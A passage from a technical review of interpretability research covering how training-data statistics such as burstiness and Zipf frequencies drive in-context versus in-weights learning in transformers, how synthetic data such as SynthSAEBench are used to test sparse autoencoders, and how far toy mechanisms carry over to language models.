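Zucchet and colleagues reconcile the two sets of results by noting that low variety speeds up the early learning of attention, while high variety is better in the long run. This suggests starting with a small repeated set and adding more examples later. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 experiments, a transformer learning parity gained more from a set that grew in six stages than from one that stayed the same size.

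Repetition could also affect which solution the network reaches, as well as how soon. In the Markov chain task, slowing the formation of the induction head raised the number of chains needed for generalisation, so speeding it up should lower that number. Repetition within a sequence might speed it up, unless it also lets the network predict well enough with another rule, such as choosing the most frequent value.

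## Bursts, rare classes and learning from context

In natural text, a surname that most articles never mention may occur ten times in one. Researchers call this clustering burstiness. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested whether burstiness and other statistics of language help explain in-context learning, the ability to answer from examples in the prompt. They contrast it with in-weights learning, in which a network answers from associations stored in its weights during training.

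### Two ways to label an image

The task uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence contains eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the network has to predict. In the basic version, each character keeps the same label throughout training.

In a bursty sequence, the query's character appears three times among the eight images. A second character also appears three times, so the network can't succeed just by giving the most common label. In a non-bursty sequence, the eight images are random and almost never include the query's character. A network can answer a bursty sequence by copying the label of a matching image or by recalling the label from its weights, but only recall works in a non-bursty sequence.

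Two tests separate the strategies:

- The in-context test shows four images each of two characters that were absent from training, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random for each sequence. Only the context reveals which label is right. The score compares the network's outputs for 0 and 1 alone, so chance is 50%.
- The in-weights test uses familiar characters with their usual labels, but none of the eight images shows the query's character. Chance is usually 1 in 1,600.

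### Settings that favour the context

Chan and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers for 500,000 steps. Unless they were varying burstiness itself, 90% of the training sequences were bursty.

- Burstiness. A larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Part of the second effect may come from the test, since non-bursty training sequences have the same form as the in-weights test.
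- Number of classes. Going from 100 characters to 1,600 had the same two effects, and so did going to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images. Each character is rarer in a larger set, but that is not the whole explanation. Even after equal numbers of exposures per character, the network with 1,600 characters was much slower to store them.
- Changing labels. In some runs, each character had several possible labels, and each sequence used one of them consistently. More labels per character led to more in-context learning. With four equally likely labels, recall can be right at most a quarter of the time, while copying still works.
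- Variation within a class. In the least varied version, a character was always the same image. Adding noise to the image, or using all 20 drawings, tended to strengthen in-context learning and weaken in-weights learning. This surprised Chan and colleagues because variation makes both strategies harder, but it evidently hindered recall more.

In all these runs the two kinds of learning traded off. They coexisted only when some characters were much more common than others. Chan and colleagues used a Zipf distribution, which gives the character of rank r a probability proportional to 1/r^α. The network learned only from context when all 12,800 characters were equally common (α = 0), and only in its weights when α was large. At α = 1, which is close to the value for words in natural languages, it did well on the in-context test and recalled the ten most common characters.

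The class shares may explain this. At α = 1, the ten most common characters make up 29% of the data, so storing them is useful, but the other 71% comes from characters that each account for less than 1%. At α = 2, the top ten make up 94%, so a network can do well by storing them and ignoring the rest.

This coexistence was limited. The networks did not store the rare characters at any exponent. At α = 1, the in-context score was also lower, though still above chance, when all labels were allowed instead of just 0 and 1, because the network often gave a label that was not in the context.

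Chan and colleagues then replaced the transformer with recurrent networks. They tried a plain version and an LSTM, which has a more elaborate memory, and trained each at 2 and 12 layers, with 15 combinations of training settings per depth. None of the 60 runs beat chance on the in-context test. The recurrent networks also did no better than transformers on the in-weights test, so a stronger tendency to memorise does not explain the failure.

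### A race between two circuits

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced these effects of the data in a network small enough to analyse in detail. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier. Its input items are random vectors scattered around a centre for each class, rather than images. The classes share 32 labels, and each sequence contains eight item-label pairs.

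The in-context solution is an induction head. In the first layer, each label attends to the item before it and stores a copy of that item's content. In the second layer, the query attends to the label whose stored copy matches the query's content, and the classifier uses that label.

None of these steps depends on a particular class, so every bursty sequence trains the same circuit. In-weights learning requires the classifier to learn a label for each class, which takes longer when there are more classes or more variation within them. The induction head forms faster when the context contains more copies of the query's class. Reddy suggests that whichever circuit first brings the loss close to zero leaves the other with little to learn from. At α = 1, the network stores the common classes early, but the many rare ones still contribute enough loss for an induction head to form. Once the induction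 head has formed, in-weights learning stops before it reaches the rare classes.

A simplified model supports this account. Reddy kept the classifier but replaced both attention layers with an idealised induction head that had only two adjustable parameters, and this model again reproduced all the effects of the data.

Which solution a network learns faster decides the outcome only if both solutions can answer every training sequence. When some training sequences lacked the query's class, Reddy's networks always ended with the in-weights solution, because copying a label from the context cannot answer those sequences. Chan and colleagues found strong in-context learning even when 10% of training sequences were of this kind, probably because they stopped training earlier.

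### Why the induction head forms suddenly

In Reddy's networks, accuracy rises slowly for a long time and then jumps. During the slow phase, the network learns to guess one of the eight labels in the context, which raises its accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. A simplified model shows why this has to come first. It has three numbers, all starting at zero: a is how strongly each label attends to the preceding item, m is how strongly the query matches the copies, and c is how well the classifier reads the label it receives. With N pairs in the context,

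y = m · eᵃ/(eᵃ + N)

z = c · (eʸ − 1)/(eʸ + 2N)

Here y sets the query's extra attention to the correct label, and z is the classifier's resulting preference for that label over the others in the context.

While c is zero, changing m or a has no effect on the loss. While m is zero, changing a has none. Only c can start to grow by itself, because reading labels from the context makes the eight that are present more likely than the 24 that are absent. With L labels in total, the initial gradient for c is

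(L − N)/(L(2N + 1))

or about 0.044 here. Once c has grown, m gets a gradient, and then a.

If the context contains every label, L equals N and the initial gradient is zero. Reddy tested this with eight labels, each appearing once per sequence, and only two of six runs formed an induction head. The number of labels matters because the easy guess it allows leads the network to the harder solution.

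### What memorisation leaves to learn

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) calculate how much one circuit slows the other. Their network has two attention layers and has to complete a pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the sequence. A fraction f_r of the tokens are rare and never recur in training. Each of the others has a usual partner, but with probability f_v the sequence pairs it with a different one.

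Once the network has stored the usual partners, it already answers the ordinary cases, so those cases contribute almost nothing to learning the induction head. Musat and colleagues prove that the average gradient for the induction head shrinks by the factor

f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v

This factor is the share of examples that the network cannot answer correctly from stored associations. If 10% of the tokens are rare and 10% of the rest have an unusual partner, the factor is 0.19. If both shares are zero, the gradient disappears. Examples that contradict an easy cue keep the gradient for XOR from disappearing in much the same way. Musat and colleagues call f_v within-class variability, but it is closer to Chan and colleagues' changing labels than to their varied drawings.

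A second theorem covers burstiness. If the relevant pair appears b times in a long context, the gradient for the induction head is b times as large.

In these experiments the in-weights circuit formed first, while in the image experiments in-context learning usually came first. Fixed tokens are probably easier to memorise than 20 drawings of a character. The proofs also assume perpendicular embeddings, fixed value matrices and weights that start in a particular low-dimensional space. Musat and colleagues showed by experiment, but did not prove, that ordinary training moves towards that space. Three directions in that space make up the induction head and a fourth stores the associations. Training only those four gave nearly the same learning curves as training the whole network.

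### In-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues had already seen in-context learning decline in some runs with less bursty data. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that it also declines when every training sequence is bursty, so that copying from the context is always enough. They trained for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long as the 2022 runs. In-context accuracy peaked later than those runs had stopped, then fell while the training loss continued to improve.

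They suspect that copying leaves a small error because attention never focuses entirely on the matching image, and that associations stored in the weights eventually do slightly better. More classes and wider networks delayed the decline of in-context learning, but deeper networks did not consistently help. A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed both the peak and the decline, while at an exponent of 2 in-context learning never appeared. Penalising large weights seemed to stop the decline for as long as they trained the networks, but those networks stored few if any associations in their weights.

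After the decline, the network still relies partly on context. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the rise and fall in a two-layer network with only two image-label pairs before the query. At the end of training, the network scored barely above chance on the usual in-weights test. But when the correct label was in the context, even beside the wrong image, the network chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. It was using stored associations to choose among the labels in the context.

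The early and late strategies both use the same second layer, whose heads copy a label from the context. In the early strategy, the first layer passes each image's content to the label after it, as in Reddy's network. In the late strategy, each position in the first layer attends mainly to itself, and the query matches the label itself. Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints and found that this hardly changed the behaviour of checkpoints from after the initial flat period, so the switch between strategies must happen in the first layer.

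Sharing a layer also helps the early strategy form. On data with reshuffled labels, where only in-context learning works, new networks got stuck on a plateau. They learned quickly when given the second layer of a network trained on ordinary data. In-context learning therefore appeared more easily in this set-up when the data did not require it.

In-context learning showed no sign of fading, even in a 12-layer network, when the matching image in the context was identical to the query instead of another drawing of the same character. Variation therefore has two opposite effects. Variation between sequences makes characters harder to memorise, which favours copying from the context, but variation within a sequence makes the match less exact, which eventually favours memorisation.

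Reddy saw no decline and suggested that larger networks might slowly memorise a finite training set. The 2025 results show that a decline does not require a large network. Reddy's items varied little within a class, so nearly exact matches could also explain why the results differ.

Networks also switched from in-context learning to memory in some runs of the Markov chain task. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* describes similar switches among four algorithms in another synthetic task, where changing only the context length or the amount of training can change which algorithm dominates.

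### Facts in the weights and in the prompt

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, studied the same question using text instead of labels. They trained an 8-layer transformer on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and major. They tested whether it could recall these facts, whether it could use facts about new people given in the prompt, and which source it relied on when the prompt contradicted the training data.

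The network learned only to recall facts from training when each biography appeared once per document. When documents instead contained two paraphrased biographies of each of three people, it learned first to read facts from the prompt and later to recall them as well. But it then followed the prompt even when the prompt contradicted facts it had learned very well.

Kim and colleagues next replaced 1% of the facts in the first biography with random ones, leaving the second correct. Copying is then right at most about 99% of the time, so recall becomes the more reliable source once it passes that level. As training went on, the network began to follow its weights in a conflict. It also lost much of its ability to read facts about new people, unless some people were much more common than others:

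| Facts replaced | Accuracy on new people, uniform | Accuracy on new people, Zipf (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

Under the Zipf distribution, the network came to answer from its weights for the most common 5% of people but continued to follow the prompt for the rarest 5%. When the distribution was skewed but the replaced facts were absent, the network mostly followed the prompt, regardless of its confidence in the answer it had memorized.

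These results fit the image experiments. Copying from the prompt remains useful when some people are rare, just as it does when some characters are rare. With consistent documents, the network kept using the prompt throughout training, perhaps because a person's name is identical in both biographies, giving an exact match. However, the runs lasted only 16,000 steps, so this use of the prompt could still decline with longer training.

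### The 2022 claims after later work

The basic trade-off also appears in other tasks. For example, *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) trained transformers on 100 orderings of the same items and varied how unevenly the orderings occurred. As the distribution became more uneven (a higher Zipf exponent), in-context accuracy fell and in-weights accuracy rose.

Burstiness combines several properties. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) separates how often the first token of an earlier pair recurs from how reliably the same token follows it again. Chan and colleagues' bursty sequences increase both. *Contrast Matters* (2026) adds that related examples alone can teach a network to copy labels indiscriminately. The context also has to contain less closely related examples, so that the network must select which label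 to copy.

Having more classes slows both in-context learning and memorisation, but it favours in-context learning because it slows memorisation more. In a task that requires an induction head, Zucchet and colleagues found that the time the network took to learn the induction head grew as the 0.79 power of the vocabulary size and the 2.25 power of the number of pairs in the context. Doubling the vocabulary therefore multiplies this time by about 1.7.

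Within-class variation helps in-context learning only up to a point. In their 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues started with 1,600 characters with 20 images each and compared two ways of enlarging the set to 256,000 images. Adding characters raised the peak of in-context learning and slowed its decline, while increasing the number of images per character to 160 lowered the peak and made the decline steeper.

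Later work narrowed the claim about Zipf distributions the most. An exponent of 1 allows both kinds of learning, but in the image task they may coexist for only a limited part of training, and in the biographies a sensible division between them also required some inconsistent facts. Skewed frequencies can also introduce a shortcut. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* reports that language models learning to compare entities first relied on how frequent the entities were. With uniform frequencies, this phase disappeared and the models learned the task sooner.

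The contrast between transformers and recurrent networks is less certain than the effects of the data. It is based on 60 runs in which recurrent networks failed to learn from context, all with one dataset and one level of burstiness. The later experiments described here used only transformers. These failures don't rule out that recurrent networks could learn from context under other conditions.

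## Synthetic features for testing sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows the true features of a network trained on natural data, so there is no direct way to check whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found them, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out. Synthetic activations make the check possible. The designer gives each feature a direction, adds up the directions of the active features, and trains an SAE on the sums alone. The designer can then compare the directions of the SAE's dictionary entries, called latents, with the true ones. The result depends heavily on how often the features fire and which of them fire together.

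### Common pairs instead of single features

A small experiment with the ReLU output model shows one way an SAE can miss the designer's features. The model has two hidden dimensions and four features, x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂. Every example contains one x feature and one y feature, each with a value between 0 and 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. The network stores x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions along one axis, and y₁ and y₂ in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. But SAEs trained on the hidden vectors mostly learned the four diagonals between these axes, each of which represents a pair such as x₁ with y₁.

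The penalty on total activity favours latents along the diagonals over latents along the designer's directions. Both sets reconstruct the hidden vector perfectly, but when x₁ has the value a and y₁ the value b, the designer's directions need a total activity of a + b, while the diagonals need √2 times the larger value. If a and b are always equal, the diagonals need 29% less activity. If they are independent, the average total activity is 0.94 for the diagonals and 1 for the designer's directions.

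One reply to this experiment is that the SAEs were right. When the two values are equal, every hidden vector lies on a diagonal, so a single latent can describe it, and the pairs describe the data better than the single features do. The experimenter accepted this. When the values are independent, the hidden vectors fill a square evenly. The two coordinates are then independent along the designer's axes but not along the diagonals, so a method that looked for independence could recover the axes. A reader therefore slightly overstated the case in objecting that the SAE has no information about the designer's choice of directions, since a different choice could have produced the same data. But an SAE is trained for low total activity, and by that measure the diagonals are slightly better.

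The penalty favors the true features over the diagonals when enough examples have only one active feature. If three quarters of the data are such examples, the average activity is 0.63 with the true features and 0.77 with the diagonals. SAEs found the true features more often on such data, but not reliably. The penalty could no longer explain the failures, so training was probably getting stuck, perhaps because the model was so small.

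### Equal and unequal frequencies

In larger tests, the frequencies alone can change the result. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents:

- TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active latents on each input.
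- BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch of inputs.
- JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold that it learns in training.
- A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the input several times, using larger and larger parts of its dictionary. This encourages it to put general features first.

When all features fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues then drew the firing probabilities from a long-tailed distribution with about the same average. The probabilities ranged from roughly 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000. TopK's recovery rate fell to 43%, while the other three rose to between 7% and 9%.

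All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance of the long-tailed data, which would normally be considered a decent reconstruction, but they recovered mainly the most frequent features. The most common 9% of features in this distribution account for about 59% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for about 99%, so an SAE can miss most of the features and still account for most of the activity.

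The data are also very crowded. The estimated critical width of a ReLU network, Ē log(n/Ē), is 20 × ln 160, or about 101 dimensions, and there are only 100. TopK still found the directions when the frequencies were equal, so the crowding did not make them impossible to find. Such tests still commonly use features that fire independently and equally often, as *Beyond SAEs* (2026) does.

### Hedging and absorption

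Dependence between features causes two further kinds of error. The first, hedging, affects SAEs with too few latents for all the features. Suppose that features are either 0 or 1, and that an SAE has a latent that fires exactly when feature 1 does but no latent for feature 2. With a fitted bias, the latent direction with the lowest squared error is

d₁ + [P(2 | 1) − P(2 | not 1)] d₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the true directions and P(2 | 1) is the probability that feature 2 fires when feature 1 does. For independent features the bracket is zero and the latent points the right way. If feature 2 fires in 30% of the examples with feature 1 and 5% of the others, the latent learns d₁ + 0.25d₂.

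Absorption can happen even if there is a latent for every feature. It arises when one feature fires only if another does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". If both have the value 1 and their directions are perpendicular, separate latents need a total activity of 2. The SAE can instead point the golden-retriever latent along the sum of both directions. That latent then reconstructs the activation perfectly by itself with an activity of 1.41, and the dog latent fires for every dog except golden retrievers.

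*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that toy studies generally find that SAEs learn the true directions in favourable conditions but fail in structured ways, such as absorption, when there is a hierarchy. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that the proofs that SAEs recover the true features assume sufficiently sparse data. These proofs therefore do not settle whether SAEs recover the true features from realistic data.

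### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, put unequal frequencies, correlations and a hierarchy into one generator. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Their directions are random, with a small adjustment to reduce overlaps. A feature's largest overlap with any other averages about 0.15. The generator produces each activation in five steps:

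1. It draws a normally distributed number for every feature. These numbers are correlated because they share 25 common random factors.
2. Feature i fires if its number exceeds Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ), the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability pᵢ. For a probability of 0.05 the threshold is 1.64. The base probabilities follow a Zipf distribution with exponent 0.5, from 0.4 down to 0.0005.
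3. Each firing feature gets a value from its own normal distribution, with negative values set to zero. The means run from 5 down to 4, and most of the standard deviations are below 1.
4. The hierarchy then removes some of these features. It contains 128 trees, each with one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, for a total of 10,880 features. A child is switched off if its parent is inactive. If several siblings are active, a random one stays on. A child's value also rises and falls with its parent's.
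5. The activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its value, plus a fixed bias.

Thresholding correlated numbers lets the designer change how often features coincide without changing how often each one fires. The hierarchy does change these frequencies, so the generator compensates in advance. Suppose a parent fires in 10% of examples and each of its four children should fire in 2%. Each child must then fire in 20% of the examples where the parent fires. If the generator drew each child with 20% probability, competition between siblings would reduce this rate to 14.8%. The generator therefore multiplies the probability by 1 + 3 × 0.2, which raises it to 32%, and each child then fires in 19.7% of those examples.

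About 34 features are active at once, so the estimated critical width is about 210. This is far below the data's 768 dimensions, which makes these data much less crowded than those of Korznikov and colleagues. However, the recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE trained on it has latents.

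### Better features, worse reconstruction

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million activations each, with 15 to 45 latents active on average and five random seeds per setting. They measured recovery in two ways. MCC pairs latents with features one to one and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. F1 treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present).

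Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1 (up to about 0.88) and MCC (up to about 0.78), although they reconstructed the activations poorly. No SAE was a near-perfect detector. Allowing more latents to be active raised recall but lowered precision. Linear classifiers trained on the true labels of the 4,096 most frequent features reached an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations contained the information needed to detect those features accurately. This comparison favours the classifiers somewhat, because each had a tuned threshold, while a latent counted as firing whenever it was above zero.

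An MCC of 0.78 is better than it looks, because even a perfect encoder doesn't bring the score close to 1. In the blog post *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes*, one of the benchmark's developers describes training 4,096 decoder directions on the true feature activations, as if the encoder were perfect, and getting an MCC of only about 0.87. Hedging would explain this, since the formula above also assumes a latent that fires at exactly the right times. The remaining error comes from features that have no latent of their own.

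Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. They choose latents one at a time, at each step picking the latent closest to the part of the activation still unexplained and subtracting its contribution. To see what this procedure was fitting, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the 16,384 features but varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. As overlap increased, the other SAEs reconstructed the activations less well, but Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed them better, even as their MCC and F1 fell.

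A dictionary of random directions shows how this is possible. The best of 4,096 random directions removes about 5% of the squared length of a random vector in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536. When many latents share few dimensions, one always points roughly towards the remaining error, so every extra step improves the reconstruction whether or not the corresponding feature is present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this is why SAEs with simple linear encoders are hard to beat. The blog post reports a similar result for a different encoder, which refines its choice of latents over several rounds. Using more than three rounds improved the reconstruction but made the latents track the true features less well.

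### Which parts of the data matter

Removing the correlations made little difference. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the correlation scale from 0 to 0.25, explained variance increased for every SAE except Matryoshka, as expected from hedging. F1 fell slightly, and MCC showed no clear pattern. They think the hierarchy and the overlaps between directions hide the effect.

The correlations were also very weak. At the standard scale of 0.1, the underlying normal variables for two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05. Two features that each fire in 5% of examples then fire together about 23% more often than chance. Larger scales do not raise the correlation much, because the generator shrinks all the correlations if any feature's shared factors would account for more than 99% of its variance. Under the published formulas, this shrinking starts at a scale of about 0.13 and keeps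 the typical correlation below about 0.08. Most of the upper half of the sweep therefore used practically the same data, and the result provides little evidence about strongly correlated features.

The published ablations deepen the hierarchy but never remove it. Matryoshka still had the best recovery and Matching Pursuit the best reconstruction with 128 trees of two children per node and six levels below the root. A version without hierarchy would be more informative, because the nested dictionary of a Matryoshka SAE seems well suited to data in which general features contain specific ones. On the equal-frequency data of Korznikov and colleagues, which have neither hierarchy nor correlations, Matryoshka recovered 0.03% of the features, as Shi and colleagues note, while TopK recovered nearly all of them. But that experiment also differs in crowding and in the number of latents, so the lack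 of hierarchy may not explain why Matryoshka did worse there.

The spread of the feature values can also change which SAE scores best. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the values more variable, MCC rose and F1 fell for all the SAEs. Strong activations make a feature's direction easier to find, but weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference. At the largest spreads, the plain SAE with a penalty on total activity had the best MCC, although it had done poorly on the standard data.

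### Does the benchmark predict results on language models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso claim that the benchmark reproduces what researchers see when they train SAEs on language models. Matryoshka SAEs do well on it despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly. Supervised classifiers detect concepts better than SAE latents do, changing the number of active latents trades precision against recall, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

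Some of these matches are weak evidence that the synthetic data are realistic. Classifiers trained on the labels should beat an SAE trained without them on almost any data, and activating more latents nearly always raises recall and lowers precision. The rankings of Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit are stronger evidence, since other synthetic data produce different rankings. But the designers already knew these results when they chose the settings, and they acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, correlations or depth of hierarchy for a language model.

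A better test is whether a new improvement on the benchmark carries over to language models. In the blog post, Claude Opus 4.6 ran its own experiments on SynthSAEBench and raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. Its most original change was the encoder that refines its choice of latents. On language models, this encoder seemed to break at the setting that had worked best on the benchmark, and at weaker settings any benefit was too small to distinguish from noise. The developer suspects that Claude partly optimised for this particular synthetic model, and planned to build a set of models with different properties. The other changes have not been shown to either help or fail on language models.

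Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also make a more modest claim, that the benchmark is a lower-bound test. Its features are linear directions by construction, as SAEs were designed to assume, so an SAE that fails here should not be expected to succeed on a language model. This is reasonable if the synthetic data are otherwise no harder than a language model's activations. The features in Korznikov and colleagues' dataset are also linear directions, and BatchTopK recovered almost none of them, yet it does fairly well on SynthSAEBench. Researchers who had tested BatchTopK only on the Korznikov dataset would have abandoned it. A failure is therefore more convincing if it persists across several plausible distributions.

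They go further by attributing the bottleneck to the SAEs rather than to the assumption that features are linear. Their results show that SAEs would have problems even if features were linear. Whether features in language models are linear is a separate question, and SAEs could be limited both by their own flaws and by features that aren't linear.

### Which scores track recovery

For SAEs trained on language models, researchers have to rely on indirect scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used SynthSAEBench to check three scores from SAEBench, the standard set of such tests. Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents and measures how well it detects a concept. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents most important for one concept and checks whether classifiers for related concepts still work. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) switches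 off the latents for a misleading cue and measures how much this corrects a biased classifier.

Chanin built synthetic versions of these tests and applied them to 35 SAEs whose true quality he could calculate. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and MCC, for features frequent enough that the SAEs should have learned them:

| Score | Latents used or switched off | Rank correlation with MCC |
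|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 |
| | 4 | 0.76 |
| | 16 | 0.49 |
| TPP | 10 (usual setting) | −0.03 |
| | 500 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 (usual setting) | 0.65 |
| | 100 | −0.15 |
| | 500 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best, but its scores hit a ceiling. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE scored above 99% on single features, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP was uninformative at its usual setting. SCR looked acceptable at its usual setting, but an ideal SAE with the true directions and activations scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. This casts some doubt on earlier comparisons, such as the one on Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page, which reports that SCR scores get worse as most SAEs grow but not as Matryoshka SAEs do, and presents this as an advantage of Matryoshka SAEs.

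MCC and F1 also measure different things. In most of the SAE types, F1 fell as more latents became active, while MCC rose or levelled off. The best number of active latents therefore depends on whether a researcher wants accurate directions or accurate detectors. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) warns that when the true directions are very similar, a high cosine similarity is weaker evidence that a latent matches a particular feature, because one latent can resemble several.

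Sparse probing scores correlate with MCC even though sparse probing never uses the latents' directions, presumably because SAEs that detect features well usually learn good directions too. When Chanin shuffled the directions of an SAE trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, its sparse probing score fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, and its automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790. Korznikov and colleagues found a related problem with the same language model, where SAEs with some components fixed at or near random values scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

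Chanin repeated the synthetic tests on three altered versions of the data. Among the trained SAEs, the correlation between SCR and MCC was 0.90 when feature values varied more, 0.30 when features fired half as often and −0.10 when they fired 1.5 times as often. These figures are rough because each version had only five trained SAEs. Sparse probing ranked the SAEs correctly or almost correctly in two versions, but its correlation with MCC was zero when features fired half as often. Chanin attributes the zero to MCC, which did not rise or fall steadily with the number of active latents on those data.

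## When toy mechanisms appear in models trained on natural data

When researchers say that a toy result carries over to a language model, they may mean that the same behaviour appears, that the same internal structure produces it, or that the same property of the data causes it. Comparing outputs is enough to support a claim about behaviour. To support a claim about structure, researchers have to measure the internals of both networks and intervene, such as by disabling the relevant part, to show that the part has the same role in each. A claim about cause is the hardest to support, because researchers have to change the property in natural data, or find natural data in which it varies, and check that the mechanism changes too.

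The same structure can have different causes. Months form a circle because of correlations between words, while numbers in modular addition form circles without any correlations in the input, so a circle in a large model could have either origin. Shared behaviour is even weaker evidence of an underlying similarity. Some rankings of SAEs on SynthSAEBench match those on language models, but the benchmark's features may still be quite unlike the models' features.

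### Hierarchical data and three mechanisms

In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) make the ambitious claim that one property of the data, a hierarchy of hidden variables, causes three phenomena in language models. The first is the induction head. The second is the function vector, a compact representation of a task that a network builds from examples in its prompt. Adding this vector to the network's activations on a different prompt makes the network do the task there. The third is self-repair, or the Hydra effect, in which later parts of a network make up for a part that researchers have disabled.

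The toy sequences have 128 tokens, divided into 16 segments of eight. One of four global states applies to the whole sequence. Each segment also has one of 16 local states, and each global state favours its own subset of these. The first six tokens in a segment depend only on the local state. The seventh is a fixed cue, and the eighth depends on both states, with a weight of 0.8 on the global one. To predict the eighth token well, a network has to infer the global state from earlier segments and the local state from the current one. The flat version has no global state, so the eighth token depends only on the local state.

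Rohweder and colleagues trained ten pairs of six-layer transformers, one of each pair on each kind of data, and measured the three phenomena:

- For induction heads, they showed the network random tokens with one token repeated, and measured how much attention the second occurrence paid to whatever had followed the first.
- For function vectors, they took a layer's attention output at the end of the first 15 segments and added it while the network processed the last segment alone. The score is the rise in the correct token's logit, the number that the network converts into a probability.
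- For self-repair, they set the output of one attention head to zero and measured how much the support for the correct token rose in later layers.

All three scores were near zero on flat data and much higher on hierarchical data. The average difference within a pair was between 1.8 and 4.5 times its standard deviation, and every comparison remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Disabling whole layers instead of heads produced a weaker difference in self-repair, which was not significant after the correction.

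The near-zero scores are less informative than they look, because in flat data the earlier segments contain no information about the last one. A vector taken from them can hardly help, and networks trained on flat data had no reason to carry anything from one segment to another. Hierarchical sequences are also more repetitive. If each global state favours four of the 16 local states, a favoured state returns in about four of the 16 segments, and its usual tokens recur with it. This is a form of burstiness, which encourages induction heads even without hierarchy. Networks in the copying task formed them with only a repeated trigger and output. Rohweder and colleagues therefore go too far, at least for induction heads, when they conclude that their results establish "the absolute necessity of hierarchy".

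### What the hierarchy theorems assume

The theory behind the experiment makes six assumptions. The first is a technical condition on the random variables. The next three concern the data: some tokens depend on both levels of the hierarchy, the context contains information about both levels, and separate parts of the context give independent evidence about the global variable. The last two concern the trained network. Its gradients for separate pieces of evidence must be nearly perpendicular, and the correct token's logit must level off as redundant estimates of the global variable add up.

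From the assumptions about the data, it follows by Bayes' rule that the evidence for a global state z adds up over the parts x₁ to xₘ of the context:

log p(z | x₁, …, xₘ) = log p(z) + Σᵢ eᵢ(z, xᵢ) − log p(x₁, …, xₘ)

Here eᵢ is the logarithm of the probability of part i given z. A network that minimises its loss therefore has to combine evidence from several parts of the context. Rohweder and colleagues connect this to induction heads and function vectors, but the theorem does not specify how the network combines the evidence, and in particular it does not require a head that attends to the token after an earlier match. In a further theorem, they use the perpendicular gradients to argue that different parts of the network can specialise in different pieces of evidence.

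The theorem on self-repair concludes that removing one of two redundant units does not lower the correct token's logit on average. Let μ be the contribution of the removed unit, ν that of everything else, and φ the logit. Then

φ(ν + μ) ≈ φ(ν) + ∇φ(ν)·μ + ½ μᵀHμ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of φ. The proof takes the average of μ to be about zero once the global state and ν are given, so the middle term vanishes. The levelling-off makes the last term zero or negative. But a unit that contributes about zero on average is dispensable almost by assumption. The proof also keeps ν fixed, while in self-repair the later parts of the network change what they do.

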